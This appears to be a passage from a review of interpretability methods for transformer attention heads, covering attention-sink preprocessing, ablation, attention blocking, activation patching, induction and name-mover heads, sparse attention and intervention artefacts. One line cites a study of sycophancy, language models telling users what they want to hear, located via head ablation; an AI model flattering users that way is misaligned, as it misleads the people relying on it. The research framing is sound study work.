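The most useful number to add is how much attention the preprocessing removed. Head A's result could be reported in full as 0.08 of the attention going to the parent, or 0.80 after dropping BOS, which held 0.90. The 0.80 then clearly describes only a tenth of the head's attention. An average over many positions needs more detail, because a head may be almost idle at most of them and highly active at a few. Reporting the distribution of the removed share, or separate results for positions where it is small, would show such variation.

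Studies should report the result on raw weights next to the corrected one, even when the correction is clearly justified. Kobayashi and colleagues' one-sentence footnote lets readers see that one part of the conclusion is robust and another is not. The preprocessing matters little if the two results agree, but if they disagree, the researcher should explain which assumption is responsible and why it suits the claim. The methods should also state the order of the steps, the layers and heads included, the text lengths and the rule for identifying sinks. Saying only that attention sinks were removed is not enough, because one published rule marks a single token as a sink and another marks most of the input.

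Researchers should choose the preprocessing before they look at the main results, or choose it on separate data. Picking the best of 144 heads already favors lucky results, and keeping the best of several preprocessing methods adds to that. A control has to go through the same steps as the real data, since the steps may create some structure by themselves. If the trained model's maps are symmetrized and corrected for background, maps from a model with random weights should be too.

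Reporting both versions of the map still doesn't show which one reflects what the model does. That requires an intervention designed to test the specific claim. To test whether the attention on BOS is irrelevant to head A, a researcher could stop that head from attending to BOS, let softmax redistribute the weight, and measure the change in the model's output. If the output stays the same, BOS can safely be left out of the map for that head and those texts. If it changes, the attention on BOS was affecting the output, perhaps only by keeping the head's contribution small. Testing whether the head's attention to "baked" matters requires a different experiment that removes that attention and leaves the weight on BOS unchanged.

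## Interventions on attention heads and circuits

To find out whether head A's attention to "baked" matters, an experimenter has to change that attention while the model runs and see what happens to the output. The three common interventions are ablating a whole head, blocking the attention between two positions, and copying an activation from one run of the model into another.

### Ablating, blocking and patching

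Setting a head's output to zero removes the effect of both its attention weights and the value vectors it passes on. If performance drops, the network was using something from that head, though not necessarily what the attention map suggests. A narrower ablation disables only the queries and keys. The head still passes on value vectors, but the words no longer affect how it weights them.

Blocking attention tests a single connection between two positions. The experimenter sets one position's score for the other to minus infinity in chosen heads and layers, and softmax shares the freed weight among the remaining tokens. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked the last position's attention to parts of statements that models were completing, such as "Beats Music is owned by", over several neighbouring layers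 at a time. Blocking the relation ("is owned by") did the most harm in earlier layers, and blocking the subject ("Beats Music") in later ones. They concluded that the last position first gathers information about which kind of fact to supply, then extracts the answer from the subject's position.

Removing a single attention link is the intervention that most closely matches what people read off an attention map. But it blocks only the direct route between two tokens. If "by" has already picked up information from "Music", the last position can still get it from "by". The freed weight also goes to other tokens, so part of any effect may come from the extra attention they receive.

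Patching uses two prompts, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", and the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to", which should continue with "John". The usual measure is the difference between the two names' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. Suppose Mary's logit minus John's is 3 for the original prompt and −3 for the altered one. The experimenter runs the altered prompt but replaces one head's output with its output from the original run. If the difference rises from −3 to −1, patching that head alone has closed a third of the gap. Copying the head's output from the altered run into the original run tests how much the original answer depends on the head.

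A patched activation is one the model produced, but on a different prompt from the activations around it. Patching measures only the effect of information that differs between the two prompts. Both prompts need a name next, so a head that only signals that a name comes next would have the same output in both runs and would appear to do nothing.

### Induction heads

The best case for starting from attention patterns is the induction head, studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022). If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, an induction head at the second "Ada" attends to "Lovelace" and makes the model more likely to predict it. In general, after the sequence A, B, and then A again, the head makes B more likely.

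This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier one copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Lovelace" also records that "Ada" came before it. The induction head's query at the second "Ada" then matches the key at "Lovelace".

An induction head's attention pattern is easy to recognise when the input is the same random sequence of tokens twice. In the second copy, the head attends a fixed distance back, to the token that followed the current one in the first. Grammar and familiar phrases can't explain this pattern, because random tokens have neither. This test is therefore much stricter than picking a head that links "baked" to "cake" in ordinary text.

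Olsson and colleagues also ablated heads and checked whether the heads raised the probability of the tokens they attended to. The attention pattern had led to a real mechanism, but the causal evidence for its wider importance was strongest in small models without feed-forward layers. Removing induction heads from these models damaged in-context learning, the ability to predict later tokens better by using earlier ones. For larger models, the evidence was mostly correlational. The heads formed during training at about the same time as in-context learning improved sharply.

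### Heads that attend to the right name and suppress it

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how the smallest GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use this information to reduce the last position's attention to "John". Late heads, called name movers, then attend to "Mary" and raise its probability.

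Two other late heads, which Wang and colleagues called negative name movers, also attend strongly to "Mary" but lower its probability. Someone reading only the attention maps would probably conclude that all these heads help the model predict "Mary" as the recipient of the drink, and would be wrong about these two.

The two kinds of head attend alike but differ in their value–output part. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, write a head's direct contribution to the logit of an answer $y$ as

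$$\phi_{ij} = A_{ij}\;\left(u_y \cdot W_O v_j\right)$$

where $u_y$ is the vector that the model uses to turn the residual stream into a logit for $y$. The attention weight is never negative, so the sign comes entirely from the bracket. With invented numbers, two heads could compare like this:

| Head | Weight on "Mary" | Effect per unit of weight | Contribution to Mary's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
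| Name mover | 0.8 | +5 | +4.0 |
| Negative name mover | 0.8 | −3 | −2.4 |

For an induction head, the bracketed term in the formula is positive for the token the head attends to, because the head copies that token. Only for this reason is the head's attention pattern a good guide to its effect. The formula leaves out effects a head has by changing the input to later layers, so a contribution near zero doesn't show that the head has no effect.

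It is less clear why training produces heads that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues suggested that these heads hedge the model's predictions, which limits the penalty for confident mistakes. McDougall and colleagues, cited by Gema and colleagues, later described "copy suppression" heads, whose value–output part inhibits copying.

The same circuit shows how backup heads can hide a head's effect. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only about 5%, because other heads that normally contribute little took over. Suppose a main head adds 3 to the logit difference, and a backup head adds 2.8 only when the main head is removed. Ablating the main head then lowers the difference by only 0.2, and ablating the backup alone has no effect. A small ablation effect therefore shows that the model can manage without a head, but the model may still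 use that head in normal operation.

One remedy is to test heads in combination. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) suppresses the heads it has already selected while measuring each additional one. This can reveal a head that matters but looks dispensable when tested alone.

### Early head-removal studies

Researchers began removing heads systematically in 2019. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig removed heads from a translation model and from BERT. They could remove most heads individually with little loss in performance, and some layers worked with a single head. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues pruned 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English-to-Russian translation model, and BLEU fell by only 0.15.

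These results discouraged researchers from treating every head's attention map as part of the explanation. But the removed heads may still have been useful before pruning. Backup heads could account for some of the single-head results, and Voita and colleagues kept training the model while they pruned it, so the surviving heads could adapt. Their experiment shows how few heads a translation model can learn to work with.

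It also gave some support to interpreting heads by their attention patterns, because the heads that survived longest tended to have recognisable roles, such as attending to a neighbouring word, following a grammatical relation or picking out rare words. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) later found in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* that removing single heads with very high attention to BOS barely changed MMLU accuracy, so this pattern can serve as a warning that a head may matter little.

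### How often guesses from attention survive

Many researchers now use attention to form hypotheses and intervention to test them. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) states that attention scores identify candidate heads and ablation tests whether the model relies on them. It counts only the drop in performance beyond that caused by ablating randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Kadem and Zheng defend much the same approach.

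There seems to be no general figure for the share of candidates that pass the test, but several studies from 2026 give partial answers.

In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied four models that answer questions about one of several images. They first ranked each model's 1,152 heads by how reliably the head attended most to the right image. Given ten images, the best head attended most to the right one 79–84% of the time, compared with 57% accuracy for CLIP, a model built to match images with text. They then ranked the heads again by how well a small trained network could identify the right image from the head's output.

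Between 35 and 47 heads were in the top 100 by both attention and output. Two unrelated rankings would share about nine, so attention is informative about output, but most of the top 100 heads by attention were not in the top 100 by output.

Park and colleagues then zeroed groups of heads while the model read the part of the question that identifies the image. Removing heads from both lists lowered accuracy most consistently. Removing heads chosen only for their attention had a modest and less consistent effect. Removing heads chosen only for their output was hard to distinguish from removing random heads.

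The 35–47% figure measures agreement between two ways of choosing heads. It is not a survival rate, because the ablations tested groups of heads rather than individual ones. The groups may also differ in other ways. Heads on both lists may attend more accurately than heads only on the first, in which case their larger effect would be weaker evidence for the value of examining outputs.

Gema and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. Their models had to answer questions by understanding a passage in a long text, without copying its wording. For instance, a head might read from "Eiffel Tower" to help produce the name "Yuki". They ranked the heads twice with the same procedure, once using the full contribution $\phi$ and once using only the attention weight. They ablated a head by replacing its query with an average query.

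The unaltered Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. Removing the top 50 heads by contribution lowered the score to zero, and removing the top 50 by attention lowered it to 0.148. Removing random heads never lowered it below 0.358. In Gemma-3-27B, however, the attention ranking sometimes did better. Removing its top 20 heads left a score of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the contribution ranking. Gema and colleagues conclude that attention alone is competitive on average but less reliable across models.

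Attention can pass a causal test quite well, at least for groups of heads, but the result depends on how the researcher uses attention to choose heads. An older method looks for heads whose most-attended token matches the next token of the answer. Removing the 50 heads it chose still left Qwen3-8B with a score of 0.292. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) compared two ways of detecting heads that retrieve information, one based on the most-attended token and one on copying. The two sets of heads overlapped by only 22% in a Qwen model and 47% in an OLMo model.

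Studies of other transformers found mismatches in both directions:

- *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) examined a transformer that makes predictions from tables. Two heads in its first layer had almost equally concentrated attention, but only one had a large ablation effect.
- In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), a model for a number-theory problem gave the inputs for the primes 11 and 13 the most attention. Patching ranked 13 second but left 11 out of the top ten, and the input it ranked first, for the prime 31, received almost no attention in the head examined.
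- *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, found an influential head by ablation that none of its six screening measures had flagged.

If researchers ablate only the heads with striking attention maps, they will discover which of their guesses were wrong, but they will miss any important heads whose maps look unremarkable.

### Ambiguous words in a small and a larger model

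*Start Making Sense(s)* selected attention heads by their attention patterns and then ablated them in two Pythia models, with 14 million and 410 million parameters. The word before "lamb" can show whether it means meat, as in "marinated lamb", or an animal, as in "friendly lamb". The study looked for heads that attend from "lamb" to the word before it, and whose attention to that word grew during training as the model got better at separating the meanings. It measured this separation by how well distances between the vectors for "lamb" in different sentences predicted human judgements of how related the meanings were.

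In the 14M model, one head gave the helpful word an average weight of 0.76. But when the researchers inserted a phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb", this head attended mostly to "of". A second head in the same layer still attended to "friendly". In the 410M model, several heads kept attending to the helpful word when its position or part of speech changed.

The researchers then zeroed the query and key matrices of the chosen heads and of baseline heads from the same layers. By the end of training, the 14M model's vectors explained 15% of the variation in human judgements. Disabling the chosen heads lowered that share by about 3 percentage points more than disabling the baseline heads did. In the 410M model, whose vectors explained 52%, the extra drop was about 0.1 points averaged over layers, and there was none in the best layer.

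The heads with the more convincing attention patterns therefore had a much smaller effect, probably because of redundancy. The ablation disabled up to two of 24 heads in the small model and six of 384 in the larger one, leaving many others that could do the same work. As the small model shows, a head that mostly attends to the previous word can still be important for telling meanings apart when the helpful word always comes immediately before the ambiguous one, but calling it a disambiguation head would misdescribe its function.

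### Making attention sparse

When dozens of heads contribute to the same task, even a sound experiment can give results that are hard to use. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further trained existing models to use fewer connections. They multiplied the attention weight for each pair of positions in each head by a gate set to either 1 (open) or 0 (closed). Training closed as many gates as possible while keeping the model's prediction error close to the original.

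GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections, and its loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, and its loss rose only from 2.25 to about 2.29. With so few connections, most positions in a GPT-2 head attend to nothing, which ordinary softmax doesn't allow.

Draye and colleagues used patching to rank the heads on a task of copying a sequence of letters. To account for 90% of the model's preference for the right letter, they needed 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and nine in the sparse version. The nine showed clean induction patterns. Across their tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

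A closed gate is stronger evidence than a small softmax weight, because it proves that nothing passed directly between those positions in that head. But an open gate doesn't show whether the head raises or lowers an answer's probability. The nine heads also explain only the retrained model. The original GPT-2 used more heads for the task, and the two models may compute the answer differently even though their losses are similar. Sparse training is therefore more promising for building a model that people can inspect than for explaining one already in use.

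### Explaining why a head attends where it does

Ablation and patching leave open why a head chose one token over another. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic approached this question through features, which are directions in a model's internal vectors that often correspond to recognisable properties, such as "this word is an adjective". If the vector at position $i$ is approximately a sum of features $f_a$, and the vector at position $j$ a sum of features $g_b$, the dot product behind the attention score splits into one term for each pair:

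$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_{a}\sum_{b} \left(W_Q f_a\right)\cdot\left(W_K g_b\right)$$

One pair of features might contribute 3.5 to an attention score of 4, and all the other pairs the remaining 0.5. The researcher can then say which property of the attending position matched which property of the attended one.

Draye and colleagues trace how their sparse GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small". Five connections from "large" to the last position carry 80% of the influence that the features for "large" have on the answer. In the ordinary GPT-2, the same share ran through more than 40 heads. In the sparse model, features of the quoted word at the last position mainly drive the queries, while features for "opposite" and "large" drive the keys. Draye and colleagues report that this agrees with Anthropic's analysis of a similar sentence.

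Splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features explains more than an attention map can, but some of the score may remain unexplained because features reconstruct a model's vectors only approximately. Softmax also depends on differences between scores, so a feature pair that adds 3.5 to every token's score doesn't explain why the head gave one token more weight than another.

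### When the intervention itself misleads

The strongest objection to relying on interventions is that they produce artefacts of their own. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) documents several in the smallest GPT-2, starting with a programming error in existing code. The model joins its heads' outputs end to end, then mixes them with the output projection. The faulty code zeroed a head-sized slice after this mixing, so it removed part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's.

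On a task of completing a repeated four-word sequence, the faulty effects correlated at only 0.06 with the correct ones, and the two methods shared none of their top five heads. Nothing in the results would have revealed the mistake, since the faulty version also ranked the heads, with effects that looked meaningful.

The choice of measure can also hide effects. GPT-2 got 99.5% of the copying examples right, so removing a head could make it much less confident without changing its accuracy. It got none of the arithmetic problems right, so its accuracy there could not fall. Huang instead used the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change even when accuracy does not.

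*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* made attention uniform in the five and ten heads that best matched known gene regulation, and the model's score stayed at 0.704. Zeroing the output of whole feed-forward layers did not change the score either. The model may be highly redundant, as the paper argues, or the score may be insensitive to any intervention of that size. The null result is therefore weaker evidence against those heads than it first appears.

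Unfamiliar activations are harder to avoid. Replacing a head's output with its average instead of zero reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since an average of many outputs may not resemble any real one. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), which combined ablation with patching, reports that its findings depended partly on what the researchers substituted for a head's output, the order of the prompt and how they read off the answer.

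Controls deal with some of these problems. Huang chose five heads using half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.41 per head, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for random heads from the same layers. This is good evidence that the heads matter for the task, but not that they matter only for this task, because removing them also hurt arithmetic. The difference between the effects on the two tasks was not statistically significant, and it shrank in a larger repeat of the experiment.

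These artefacts mean that interventions must be run carefully, but they are still needed because attention maps can't show whether a head suppresses the token it attends to. Ablation can't replace attention patterns either. The copying task is a standard test for induction, yet three of Huang's five heads are in the first layer. Induction heads can't exist there because they need an earlier head to have recorded which token came before which. Ablation found heads that the task depends on, but working out which heads do the matching still requires looking at where they attend.
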